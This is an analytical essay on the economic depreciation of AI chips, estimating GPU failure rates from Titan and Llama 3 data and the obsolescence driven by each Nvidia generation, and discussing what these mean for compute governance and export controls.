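# How AI chips lose value across hardware generations, and what this means for compute governance and AI races

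## What it means for an AI chip to lose value

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor designed to train and run AI models. Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) dominate the market, while Google designs its own chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). One chip can cost tens of thousands of dollars, and its value usually falls over time, which is called economic depreciation. Book depreciation, by contrast, is the share of the purchase cost that a company records as an expense each year. Economic depreciation affects how often AI companies have to buy new hardware. It also matters for compute governance, the attempt to steer AI development by controlling or monitoring the chips it needs.

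Consider an Nvidia A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory that its owner bought new in late 2022. Four years later, someone might ask whether it works, how much rent it brings in per hour, what it would sell for, and what value it has in the owner's accounts.

An older A100 probably still works. Hashrate Index (2026), which follows the used-hardware market, lists the A100 among the most actively traded data-centre GPUs, which would be odd if most of the older ones had failed. Princeton CITP's post *AI Chip Lifespans* gave a rental rate of $1.35 an hour for December 2025, and Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported in October 2026 that A100s cost more to rent than in January. I therefore use $1.40 an hour as a rough estimate. Advertised rents can differ considerably from what customers pay. For the newer H100, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at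 $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a median advertised price of $3.53 for the same month as that transaction price.

The sale price is even less certain. Laurent (2026), in *Used AI GPU Prices 2026*, found refurbished 40-gigabyte A100s at about $7,800 and cites a Reddit commenter who put used ones at $2,000 to $4,000. Neither figure comes from a record of completed sales. The value in the accounts depends on what the owner paid and how many years they write it off over. Introl's *Secondary GPU Markets*, a vendor's blog post, puts the price of a new card at $15,000 or more. If the owner writes off $15,000 evenly over six years, $5,000 remains after four years, but nothing remains if they chose a four-year life.

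A full year's rent at $1.40 an hour comes to about $12,300, which is more than the card would sell for. The rent is this high because it also has to cover the server around the card, the electricity, the building, the staff, and the hours when nobody is renting.

### Why value falls

Some chips permanently stop working, which leaves them worth little more than their parts. The failure rate is the share of working chips that fail this way in a year.

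Other chips work as well as they did on the first day but lose value through obsolescence, because newer chips do the same work more cheaply. Princeton CITP describes a data centre with a fixed supply of power, where a newer chip brings in several times the revenue per kilowatt of an older one. Every old chip left running there uses electricity that a better one could use. A chip reaches its retirement date when it is no longer worth its running cost, or the power and space it occupies.

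A chip's value can also change because demand for computing power shifts, even when the chip itself stays the same. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* describes a case from November 2026. The US government tightened its rules on advanced chips in South-east Asia and announced a clampdown on data centres that rent restricted hardware to Chinese firms. Asian neoclouds (younger cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) were left with spare capacity and tried to sell it to American customers. The rent for an Nvidia B300 fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19. The new rules may not explain the whole fall, since Ronit Jain, whose company compiles the price index, said that prices had already slipped during October. Even after the fall, the rent was 58% higher than the $4.55 charged a year earlier, when the model was newer.

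Combining the different kinds of value loss into a single rate of decline can give badly wrong answers to policy questions, though it does little harm for some purposes, such as a quick estimate of resale value. To use invented numbers, suppose an analyst finds that resale prices fall 30% a year and uses that rate to estimate how much computing power a country will have five years after an export ban. The analyst would conclude that the country will have 17% of what it started with. But chips still work after their price drops. If 5% of them fail each year, the country will still have 77% of its chips in working order.

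If a country couldn't get new chips, obsolescence would leave its existing chips further behind the ones its rivals could buy, but their owners would have less reason to retire them. A single rate of value loss fitted to 2026, when rents for several older chips rose, could be negative. Using that rate to estimate how many chips still work would wrongly show the number growing even if no chips were added.

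### Four measures of what a chip is worth

People who argue about chip values often measure value in different ways without noticing. In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, Rajgopal (2026) distinguishes four of these measures while trying to reconstruct Meta's chip fleet from public data.

Book value is historical cost, meaning what the company paid, minus the depreciation charged so far. For the example A100, it is $5,000. The figure is easy to audit, but it depends on the chip's useful life, the period over which the company expects to use it. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, stresses that each company estimates this period itself and that it is not a physical property of the hardware. Hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-centre owners, used to assume three or four years for servers and now mostly assume five or six. The A100's book value would be about $4,100 under Meta's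 assumption of five and a half years, and $3,000 under the five years that Amazon applies to part of its equipment. Investors disagree sharply about whether these estimates are realistic.

Companies' annual depreciation charges can differ less than the useful lives they state for their chips suggest, because a company depreciates only a chip's cost minus its residual value, the amount it expects to get for the used chip. An owner who plans to sell a $15,000 A100 for $7,500 after three years charges $2,500 a year, the same as an owner who plans to run it for six years and then throw it away.

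Value in use is what the chip will earn in its owner's business, discounted because money next year is worth less than money now. If the owner expects the A100 to earn $3,000 a year after power, space and upkeep for three more years, its value in use at a 10% discount rate is about $7,500. This is the figure to use when deciding whether to keep or replace a chip. But outsiders can't see it, and Rajgopal warns that the management forecasts behind it tend to be optimistic.

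Exit value is what a buyer would pay today. For this card, that is somewhere between $2,000 and $7,800, if the asking prices and the Reddit comment are any guide. Hourly rent helps estimate exit value, but a buyer pays for the rent they expect the card to earn, after costs and risk. The market for used AI chips is also thin, and according to Hashrate Index, private sales can close well below public listings.

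Replacement value is the cost of buying the same amount of useful work today, usually with a different chip, so it depends on the type of work. Laurent found new 40-gigabyte A100s still listed at $10,000 to $12,000, but that price overstates their replacement value if a newer chip does the same work for less. If a new chip costs $40,000 and does ten times as much work as an A100, replacing the A100's work costs $4,000. If the new chip runs the job only five times faster, perhaps because memory limits it, the replacement cost is $8,000.

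On these partly invented numbers, an owner whose card has a value in use of $7,500 would keep it if the best offer were $4,000, even though a rival could buy the same capacity new for that price. If the card's expected earnings dropped to $1,000 a year, its value in use would fall to about $2,500 and the owner would do better to sell. The buyer would then keep using the card, so selling a chip doesn't remove it from the world's supply.

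### Nvidia's generations

A hardware generation is a family of chips that share one design. Nvidia names its generations after scientists.

| Approximate date | Generation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Volta | V100 |
| 2020 | Ampere | A100 |
| 2022 | Hopper | H100 |
| 2023–24 | Hopper, updated | H200 |
| 2024–25 | Blackwell | B200 |
| 2025–26 | Blackwell Ultra | B300 |
| 2026–27 | Rubin | Rubin rack systems |

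The dates from Hopper onwards come from *GPU Depreciation*, an anonymous wiki page, so they are best read as approximate. Nvidia released the A100 three years after the V100. Since Hopper, it has released a new chip roughly every year, though Princeton CITP puts the interval at 12 to 18 months. Some of these chips are updates to existing designs, such as the H200, which is a Hopper processor with more and faster memory. Wholly new designs have still come about every two years, so treating each annual release as a full generation overstates how fast old chips fall behind.

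Buyers also have to wait for chips after a launch. Nvidia presented Rubin in January 2026, and according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026), the first production shipments came in the quarter that ended on 25 October and brought in nearly $20 billion. The example A100 was about to be replaced as the newest design when its owner bought it, and by late 2026 it was three designs behind.

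### Training and inference

A chip so far behind still finds customers largely because AI chips do two kinds of work. In training, a model learns from large amounts of data. Inference means running the trained model, for instance to answer a user's question. Training a leading model can require tens of thousands of chips with fast connections between them, and the few companies that do it want the newest hardware. Inference can be split into much smaller jobs, since a single copy of a model needs relatively few chips, and many customers will accept a slower answer if it is cheap.

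Old chips often move from training to inference. MBI Deep Dives' *Why I don't worry (as much) about big tech's depreciation schedule* describes an example in which an A100 is used for training in 2021, fast inference by 2024, and then lower-priced work, such as large batches of queries that don't need immediate answers. Princeton CITP calls this pattern a "value cascade", with general scientific and technical computing as the final stage.

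Some AI chips remain useful for many years. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) cites a note from the research firm Alpine Macro saying that Google was running seven- to eight-year-old TPUs at full use. According to the same note, software improvements have made the A100 two to three times faster than it was at launch. The Russian-language article *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) describes the older V100 as suitable for some mid-sized language models. Ornn Data's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* suggests that older GPUs may stay useful because they can run open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. This mechanism is plausible, though Ornn sells data on GPU prices and may have a commercial interest in the question.

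Princeton CITP doubts that the cascade can support high prices for old chips. Nvidia sells far more new hardware than the traditional buyers of used chips can absorb, and each new generation sends more old chips their way. In December 2025 the centre argued that A100 and H100 rents had fallen to little more than running costs. The recovery in rents since then has weakened that evidence, but it doesn't rule out a glut, which would show up only once supply caught up with demand.

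An earlier post, Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips*, assumed that computing hardware has a useful life of one to three years. That is a reasonable estimate of how long chips stay at the frontier of training, but it looks too short for how long they do paid work, since A100s from 2022 are still being rented. Rajgopal's caution also applies here, because a chip that still works or is still rented may not have earned back what its owner spent on it.

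### Why governments care about chips, and about their age

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) sets out the basic case for governing AI through its hardware. Anyone can copy data, algorithms or a trained model at almost no cost, but a chip is a physical object that only one party can use to capacity at a time. Inspectors can count chips and check their specifications, and big training runs need data centres that are hard to hide. Very few firms make the hardware. At the time of the paper, TSMC manufactured most of the world's advanced AI chips using lithography machines that only ASML produced, and Nvidia held over 90% of the market for data-centre GPU design. Controls on new chips, however, do not remove the chips a country already has. How long those chips keep working determines how long the country can rely on its stockpile, and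 how far a register of past sales differs from the number of chips actually running. The move to inference makes governance harder still because, according to Sastry and colleagues, individual deployments of a model are much harder to detect than large-scale training.

### The modelling steps

A model that can answer such questions keeps the causes of lost value apart and brings them together only where the question requires it. The work goes in this order:

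1. Estimate the failure rate, and how it changes with age and heavy use.
2. Measure how much each generation improves on the last, both in price-performance (computing operations per second per dollar of purchase price) and in work done per unit of electricity.
3. Combine those estimates with rents and running costs to calculate what a chip is worth at each age and when its owner should retire it.
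4. Compare the results with what people pay to rent and buy old chips. A mismatch may point to a shift in demand, or to a mistake in the earlier steps.
5. Work out how accounting lives and loan terms feed into the price of computing power.
6. Add up the chips sold in each year and subtract the failures to get the installed stock, meaning all AI chips in working order. Analysts usually count it in H100-equivalents, which convert every chip into a number of Nvidia H100s according to its computing speed.
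7. Apply the failure, retirement and stock estimates to export controls, to the monitoring of chips, and to competition between AI developers.

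## Estimating how often chips fail

Reliability engineers use a survival curve, S(t), to describe how long equipment lasts. For chips, S(t) is the share that still work after t years. If a company installs 1,000 chips and 900 still work three years later, S(3) is 0.9.

The simplest curve assumes that a working chip is equally likely to fail in any month, however old it is. In that case

S(t) = exp(−δt)

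where δ (delta) is the failure rate per year. At δ = 0.05, 95% of chips survive one year and 78% survive five, and the average life is 1/δ, or 20 years. Strictly, the share that fails within a year is 1 − exp(−δ), which is a little less than δ. The difference hardly matters at 0.05, but at 0.3 the yearly loss is 26%.

To estimate δ, an analyst divides the number of permanent failures by the total chip-years that all the chips ran. That total has to include chips that were still working when the records ended, which statisticians call censored observations. Suppose an operator watches 100 chips for six years, and 22 of them fail at an average age of 2.8 years. The failed chips ran for about 62 chip-years and the survivors for 468, so δ is 22/530, or about 4% a year. An analyst who left out the survivors would calculate 1/2.8, or about 36% a year.

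Assuming a constant failure rate can be misleading when chips fail mostly at one stage of life. Manufacturing defects often show up in the first months, so a short test of new chips can overstate the long-run rate. Wear causes more failures later, so a short test can also understate it. Engineers often model both patterns with a Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/η)^k), where S(t) is the share of chips still working at age t and η sets the time scale. The failure rate falls with age if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. If a fleet lost 3% of its chips in two years, 91% would still work after six years at a constant rate, but 44% would if k were 3.

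### The Titan supercomputer

One of the most detailed public records of GPU failures comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States that ran from 2012 to 2019. It had 18,688 Nvidia K20X GPUs, one in each node. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) analysed more than 100,000 GPU-years of Titan's operation, using methods that medical researchers developed to study patient survival.

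Titan's GPUs were very reliable at first. *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* (Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues, 2018) reports one failure every seven days, compared with a projection of one a day. That is about 0.3% of its GPUs a year. Failures started to rise in July 2015 and peaked at 12 nodes a day, or 23% a year. These annual rates are rough, since a GPU that crashes a job may work again afterwards, but no constant rate could describe both periods.

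The fault was in the card that carried the GPU, not the chip itself. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's research summary, *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, traces the failures to silver sulfide corroding a resistor. Heat made the problem worse, and GPUs high in a rack failed sooner than those lower down. By July 2017, Oak Ridge had replaced about 9,500 GPUs, starting with those most likely to fail according to Nvidia's predictive model.

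The replacement GPUs failed much less often. In a simplified calculation, Zimmer and colleagues assume that the 9,500 newer GPUs lose one node a day, or about 4% a year, and that the 9,188 older ones lose five a day, or about 20% a year.

Min, Hong and colleagues later studied the 19,319 GPUs that Oak Ridge first installed before 2016 (*A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*, 2023). They counted 4,220 failures, with a cluster at about 3.5 years of age. They left out the newer GPUs because few had failed and the two batches failed in different ways.

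Dividing those 4,220 failures by 100,000 GPU-years gives an average failure rate of about 4% a year. This could be too high, because the count includes GPUs that had a double-bit error, a memory error that the hardware can detect but not correct. Zimmer and colleagues note that healthy GPUs sometimes have these errors, and that staff removed a GPU only after several of them. *SSH-Net* (2026), a reanalysis of the same data, likewise uses the time to a GPU's first recorded failure, which may come well before its last day in use.

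The 4% could also be too low, because Oak Ridge removed many risky cards before they failed. But Titan had room for 18,688 GPUs and its records cover a little over 30,000, so staff removed roughly 11,000. Even if all of those had failed, the average failure rate would be about 11% a year.

### How GATE arrived at 30% a year

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, uses a much higher figure that is also based on Titan. It assumes that the stock of computing hardware shrinks at a rate of 0.3 a year. In an appendix, Epoch AI derives this rate by taking the inverse of the average time Titan's GPUs lasted before failing, around 2.8 years. The inverse of 2.8 is 0.36, but Epoch AI gives it as roughly 0.3.

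That rate doesn't fit what happened on Titan. At a constant 0.3 a year, the machine would have lost about 4,800 GPUs in its first year, but operators saw only about one failure a week. Even at the height of the crisis, the failure rate was lower, at 23% a year. One possible explanation is that 2.8 years is the average age of only the GPUs that failed, leaving out the far larger number that didn't, as in the example of 100 chips above.

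The GPUs installed in Titan in 2017 ran there for at most two years and seven months, because Titan shut down on 1 August 2019, according to HPCwire's *OLCF Bids Farewell to Its Titan Supercomputer* (2019). Epoch AI also writes that these GPUs often lasted beyond three years, which can't be true of their time on Titan. Titan's records show that few of them failed while the machine was running, but not how long they would have lasted.

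Elsewhere in *GATE*, Epoch AI justifies the same 30% as a combination of physical wear and obsolescence. But the equation that uses this rate tracks how many operations the world's hardware can perform in a year, and an outdated chip can perform as many as when it was new. If owners also scrapped working hardware, the stock would shrink faster than chips fail, and a 30% rate might be defensible. Supporting it would require evidence about owners' decisions, which Titan's failure records can't provide.

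There is little reason to apply any single number from Titan to current chips, because an H100 server has different boards, a different kind of memory, and GPUs that give off far more heat. The pattern of failures does seem likely to carry over. On Titan, one cheap component, the same on every card, caused thousands of failures after more than two years with few problems.

### Interruptions in the Llama 3 training run

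The most often quoted failure rate for the H100 is 9% a year. Shilov's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* based it on Meta's account of training Llama 3 405B, a large language model. Meta used 16,384 H100s and recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. GPU faults caused 148 of them, and faults in the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory caused another 72.

The 9% annual rate comes from dividing 220 interruptions by 2,424 chip-years (16,384 chips running for 54 days). One of the inputs looks wrong, because Shilov gives the share of GPU faults as 30.1%, but 148 is 35% of 419. If the percentage is right and the count is wrong, the rate falls to about 8%. Shilov also multiplies the annual rate by three to get 27% over three years, but the correct figure is about 24%, because the chips that fail in one year are no longer running in the next.

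These corrections are small compared with the error of counting every interruption as a dead chip. Thousands of GPUs work in step on a training run, so a fault in one can stop the whole job. A GPU or memory fault stopped Meta's run about every six hours, although at that rate any given chip would cause a stop only once in 11 years. Staff can sometimes clear a fault by resetting the GPU, and the 148 interruptions also include failures of NVLink, the connection between GPUs. A single bad chip may also cause several interruptions before anyone removes it.

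The permanent failure rate would be 4.5% a year if half of the 220 interruptions ended with a chip that never worked again, and 1.8% if a fifth did. The rate could also be higher than 9%, since chips that failed in testing before the run, or during planned maintenance, wouldn't appear among unexpected interruptions. And 54 days is too short to measure how the failure rate changes as chips age.

A better estimate would require an operator to track each chip by serial number after a fault and record whether it recovered after a reset, returned to service after a repair, or was scrapped. Operators seldom publish such records for A100s, H100s or Blackwell chips. Error logs are easier to get, but they can't replace these records because a chip with more errors doesn't necessarily fail permanently sooner.

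### Claims of short lives and records of long ones

Shilov also reports a much more pessimistic claim, that data-centre GPUs under typical AI workloads last one to two years, or three at most. The claim comes from a quotation that Tech Fund, an investor's account on X, attributed to an unnamed AI architect at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Shilov could not verify the person's identity. BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* repeats the quotation, so it is not a second source.

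The claim fits badly with the Llama 3 run. If H100s lasted three years on average and failed at a constant rate, Meta would have permanently lost about 790 of them in 54 days. It recorded only 220 GPU and memory interruptions, some of which were presumably recoverable. Failures could still rise sharply in the second or third year, so it helps to look at machines that have run for longer.

Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, is a useful case because its operators use their chips heavily. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026) reports that Jean Zay's GPUs do intensive computing for five to six years and are busy 85% to 94% of that time, compared with only 60% to 70% in the anonymous claim. The operators then move the GPUs to lighter work for several more years. The paper spreads the emissions from making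 Jean Zay's H100s over ten years, but those H100s arrived only in 2024, so the ten years are an expectation based on older hardware.

Goedecke, a blogger, points to Summit, Titan's successor at Oak Ridge, which ran more than 27,000 V100s from 2018 to 2024 with no sign of wholesale replacement. He calls this circumstantial evidence, which seems fair. He also cites an unverified forum comment that an academic cluster lost fewer than 20% of its GPUs in six years. If true, the average loss was under 4% a year. Ma described Google's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs as running at full use. They are older than the GPUs in either example, but they are a different kind of chip.

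All this makes a three-year maximum very hard to believe, but it is little help in estimating δ, partly because anyone who visits an eight-year-old fleet sees only the chips that lasted. Even at δ = 0.3, a company that bought 100,000 chips would have about 9,000 working ones after eight years, and could truthfully report that they were fully busy. Unless the report also gives the number originally bought, readers can't tell whether few or many chips failed.

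Spare parts create a similar problem. Titan ran for nearly seven years with all its slots in use, but only because staff kept fitting new cards. Jean Zay and Summit also ran for a long time, and may have had chips replaced too. Spares can also run out. Nvidia had stopped making the K20X by the time Titan's cards began to fail in large numbers, and Oak Ridge could replace only about half of them.

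We can't infer the failure rate from retirements either, because most of the chips may still work when a cloud company withdraws its V100s or a laboratory closes a machine like Titan.

### A range for δ

Whether a failure is permanent depends partly on who owns the chip. Oak Ridge couldn't easily repair the corroded resistors, so it replaced whole GPU modules. A workshop with cheap skilled labour and a supply of donor boards might have repaired many of those modules. If 6% of chips break each year and technicians restore half, δ is 3%. Repair is most worthwhile for owners who can't buy replacements, such as those with restricted chips in China.

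For current data-centre GPUs in their first five years or so, a reasonable range for δ is 0.02 to 0.09, with a central estimate of 0.05. The Llama 3 data would imply a δ of about 0.02 if only a fifth of the GPU and memory interruptions were permanent losses, 0.045 if half were, and 0.09 if all were. The central estimate is a judgement, but it is close to the middle of these three figures and to Titan's average of 0.04.

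| δ per year | Working after 3 years | After 5 years | After 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 94% | 90% | 85% |
| 0.05 | 86% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.09 | 76% | 64% | 49% |
| 0.30 (*GATE*) | 41% | 22% | 9% |

The eight-year column is the least reliable, because it assumes a constant failure rate and no H100 is anywhere near that old. The main uncertainty is whether failures accelerate as these chips age. If δ were 0.05 for five years and then rose to 0.2, about the rate that Zimmer and colleagues assumed for Titan's older cards, 43% of the chips would still work after eight years instead of 67%. Owning more chips wouldn't reduce this risk, because chips of one generation share many components and a hidden defect could affect most of them at about the same age. Anyone using the table beyond year five should therefore run the calculation with both a constant and a rising rate.

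## Measuring how much each new generation improves on the last

Analysts can estimate how quickly obsolescence lowers a chip's value by measuring how much more work each new generation does per dollar and per watt. They have to compare chips at the same numerical precision, which is the number of bits used to represent each number. Halving the bits roughly doubles the operations per second, so comparing a new chip at 8 bits with an old one at 16 bits makes the improvement look about twice as large as it is.

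### Five chips compared

The GB200 and GB300 in this table are Blackwell GPUs that Nvidia builds into racks of 72. All figures are per GPU.

| GPU | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Memory | Approximate price | Server power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 40 GB | $15,000 (2020) | 813 W |
| H100 | 990 | 80 GB | $26,000 (2025) | 1,275 W |
| GB200 | 2,500 | 192 GB | $37,000 | 1,833 W |
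| GB300 | 2,500 | 288 GB | $42,000 | 1,944 W |
| Rubin | – | 288 GB | 5 times the GB200's work per dollar | 5.4 times the GB200's work per watt |

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives the A100's speed, memory and price. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the server power figures. It also lists the H100's speed as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which the table halves, and each Blackwell chip as equal to 2.53 H100s. The Blackwell chips' memory figures come from SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Research*, and the other two memory figures come from Nvidia.

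The H100 price is Epoch AI's estimate of what buyers paid. The two Blackwell prices are calculated from its estimates of performance per dollar, so they could be off by a few thousand dollars. Rubin is too new to have a typical price, and Nvidia's headline speeds for it are for calculations with 4-bit numbers. The table instead gives early results from Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), who compared engineering samples of Rubin with the GB200 on one language model.

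The H100 is about 3.2 times as fast as the A100 but costs far more. In early 2023, when Nvidia was selling both, a dollar spent on H100s bought only 27% more computing speed than one spent on A100s, according to Epoch AI's figures. The gain per dollar was larger with Blackwell. In late 2025, a dollar spent on GB200s bought 76% more computing speed than one spent on H100s.

A performance measure that combines different precisions can show a gain that many users won't get. Epoch AI measures performance by multiplying operations per second by the number of bits, and on that measure the GB300 offers 32% more per dollar than the GB200. But at 8 bits the two chips are equally fast and the GB300 costs more, so it offers about 12% less performance per dollar. The measured gain comes from faster 4-bit arithmetic, which doesn't help users whose models need 8 bits.

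Prices are also hard to compare, because most of these chips have no single list price and sellers quote some with a server and some without. Hashrate Index's *Introducing The AI Hardware Price Index* gives a median asking price of $68,035 per GPU for new eight-GPU B300 servers and $40,555 for new H100 servers, so the B300 costs 1.7 times as much on that basis. Comparing the B300's server price with the $26,000 price of a bare H100 would raise the ratio to 2.6, enough to cancel out Blackwell's entire advantage in 8-bit speed. Epoch AI prices Google's chips at what Google pays its suppliers, which makes them look much cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer.

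### Turning progress into a rate of value loss

Cottier and colleagues derived a depreciation rate from the growth in price-performance to work out how much of a chip's value a training run uses up. If a dollar buys 38% more computing speed each year, then a year after a company buys a chip, its rivals can get the same speed for 1/1.38, or about 72%, of the original price, so the old chip should be worth about that much.

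Cottier and colleagues express this growth as 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and 10^0.14 is 1.38. A chip that cost P is then worth

V(t) = P × 10^(−0.14t)

after t years. The rate has a 90% confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.18. The table compares the results with six-year straight-line depreciation, in which a company writes off a sixth of the cost each year, and with a newer estimate of hardware progress.

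| Method | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cottier and colleagues, 0.14 | 72% | 38% | 14% |
| Their range, 0.10 to 0.18 | 66–79% | 29–50% | 8–25% |
| Epoch AI's trend since 2023 | 67% | 30% | 9% |
| Six-year straight line | 83% | 50% | 0% |

For a $15,000 A100, the straight-line value in the accounts exceeds the formula's value by the most after about two years, when the accounts show $10,000 and the formula gives $7,900. After a little under five years, the formula's value becomes the higher of the two. At six years it is still about $2,200, while the accounts show zero.

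Cottier and colleagues calculate the cost of a training run by multiplying the value of each chip at the start of the run by the number of chip-years and by 0.32, which is 0.14 times the natural logarithm of ten. A company that ran 1,000 one-year-old A100s for 30 days would use up about $290,000 of the chips' total value of nearly $11 million.

The formula leaves out failures because Nvidia's warranty covers them. For older chips, an analyst can multiply its result by the survival curve from the previous section. At a failure rate of 5% a year, the average chip would keep about 33% of its value after three years instead of 38%.

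More seriously, the formula treats computing speed as the only thing a buyer cares about. It ignores the old chip's larger electricity bill, so it can overstate the chip's value. It can also understate that value when new chips are scarce, because buyers may not be able to get the same speed for less money by buying new ones.

The price of new H100s has fallen much more slowly than the formula predicts. According to Epoch AI, it fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, a drop of 13%, while a decline of 0.14 orders of magnitude per year would have cut it by 48%. Buyers moved to Blackwell instead of waiting for a discount, and quarterly spending on H100s and H200s fell from about $23 billion in the third quarter of 2024 to $0.6 billion at the end of 2025. Used chips may have lost value at a different rate, but checking this would require resale prices.

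### Progress since 2023

The 0.14 rate also predates Blackwell. It comes from a 2023 study of GPUs at 32-bit precision, and Cottier and colleagues note that it excludes one-time gains from lower-precision formats. As an extreme case, they tried a rate of 0.3, which means performance per dollar doubles every year. At that rate, a chip would keep 13% of its value after three years.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, puts growth in performance per dollar since 2023 at 49% (0.17 orders of magnitude) a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. These figures are in constant 2025 dollars. In dollars not adjusted for inflation, which company accounts use, the growth rate is 45%.

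This newer trend can't simply replace the old one, because Epoch AI averages over all the chips customers bought each quarter, so the figure rises when they switch to a better chip that was already on sale. Epoch AI also counts faster 4-bit arithmetic as progress.

The average also includes a long period of slow growth. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Blackwell took over. If value followed this index exactly, a chip bought at the start of 2023 would have lost about 8% of its value in the first 18 months and about half of the remainder in the following year. An average rate is fine for a forecast that spans several generations, but a one-year forecast depends much more on whether a new generation is about to ship in volume.

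### Computing speed per watt

When a data centre can't get more electricity, its owner cares more about work per watt than work per dollar. Epoch AI raises the server power in the first table by 14% to cover networking and other equipment. This brings the total to 1,453 W per H100 and 2,090 W per GB200.

- H100: 1.00 H100-equivalent / 1.453 kW = 0.69 per kilowatt
- GB200: 2.53 H100-equivalents / 2.090 kW = 1.21 per kilowatt

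The GB200 has about 1.8 times the H100's computing speed per watt. With 100 megawatts for computing equipment, an owner could run about 69,000 H100s or 48,000 GB200s. The GB200s would have the same total computing speed as 121,000 H100s.

By the same calculation, the H100 is twice as efficient as the A100 at 16 bits. But the GB300 is about 6% less efficient than the GB200 at 8 bits, because it draws more power for the same speed.

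Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) covers the period before Blackwell, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still put the annual improvement at roughly 40% in 2026. If the H100 and the GB200 are about two years apart, a 1.8-fold gain in energy efficiency is about 33% a year, slightly below that trend.

### Why tests find much larger gains

A GB200 is 2.5 times as fast as an H100 according to their specifications, but in inference tests it can be more than 50 times as fast.

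The research firm SemiAnalysis runs the most detailed public tests. Its benchmark started in 2025 as InferenceMAX, which Tom's Hardware describes as an attempt to compare neutrally the cost of producing a million tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) found in *InferenceX v2* that a GB200 produced up to 55 times as many tokens as an H100 when each user received 75 tokens a second. The GB300 reached 65 times the H100's output when both chips used 8-bit numbers, and 100 times when the GB300 switched to 4-bit numbers and the H100 stayed at 8. Lower precision therefore increased the GB300's advantage by a factor of only about 1.5.

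Much of the remaining improvement comes from how the rack connects its GPUs. An ordinary server closely links eight GPUs, while a GB200 rack links 72, so operators can spread a large model over many more chips. Patel and colleagues compared the GB200 with the B200, a chip of the same generation that sits in ordinary servers. At 60 tokens a second per user, each GB200 produced nearly three times as many tokens as a B200. At 130 tokens a second per user, the advantage almost disappeared, and the GB200 cost more per token. The advantage shrinks because faster responses mean serving fewer users at once, and eight GPUs can handle that smaller workload.

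Memory matters because a model has to reread its stored record of the conversation for every new token. In one SemiAnalysis test, the GB300's extra memory let operators use a more efficient arrangement. At mid-range response speeds, the GB300 did 2.31 times as much work per dollar as the GB200, even though each GB300 GPU cost 20% more to own and run.

### Software gains on old chips

Some of the continuing improvements in software also speed up old chips. Patel and colleagues found that both Hopper and Blackwell got faster with successive versions of vLLM, a popular program for running language models. Ma also describes software gains on the A100 since its launch.

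New chips usually have more room to improve through software. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the B200's output doubled at some response speeds, while the H200's output, tested with Nvidia's own software, didn't change because that software was already close to the limit of the hardware.

Comparing a new chip on today's software with an old result for the old chip overstates the improvement if software has since made the old chip faster. In a hypothetical case, a new chip starts out three times as fast as an old one, then software doubles the new chip's speed and makes the old one 30% faster. The new chip is now 4.6 times as fast, but an analyst who didn't retest the old chip would report six times. Ibarra and colleagues avoid this error by comparing Rubin with the GB200's current performance, and note that the gap would be wider against the GB200's early results from 2025.

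Old chips can also fall behind because programmers stop tuning software for them. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) found that Hopper chips struggled to run Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, partly because of the model's size and partly because Nvidia and vLLM's developers hadn't focused on tuning it for Hopper. Owners who can't buy newer chips would have good reason to do that work themselves.

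### Nvidia's claims and independent tests

Nvidia's claims aren't always exaggerated. In 2024 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Blackwell would run inference up to 30 times faster than the H100, and Patel and colleagues later measured an even larger gain. Their tests weren't fully independent, because Nvidia lent them systems and its engineers helped tune the results, as AMD's engineers did for AMD's chips. The bigger problem is that "up to 30 times" describes the gain at the most favourable response speed.

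Estimates for Rubin vary widely. Ibarra and colleagues measured it doing 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the GB200. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, claims ten times as much as Blackwell. In *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, Nvidia claims up to 30 times as much as the GB300, which should be harder to beat than the GB200.

The workloads explain at least some of the difference. Ibarra and colleagues used DeepSeek R1, an older model, whereas Nvidia replayed recorded sessions of AI agents writing code. An agent works through many steps and keeps adding to the text it has to store, which puts a heavy load on memory. IT Brief New Zealand reported that SemiAnalysis had yet to review Nvidia's results. Until it does, about five times is the safer figure for Rubin, though it comes from engineering samples and a single model.

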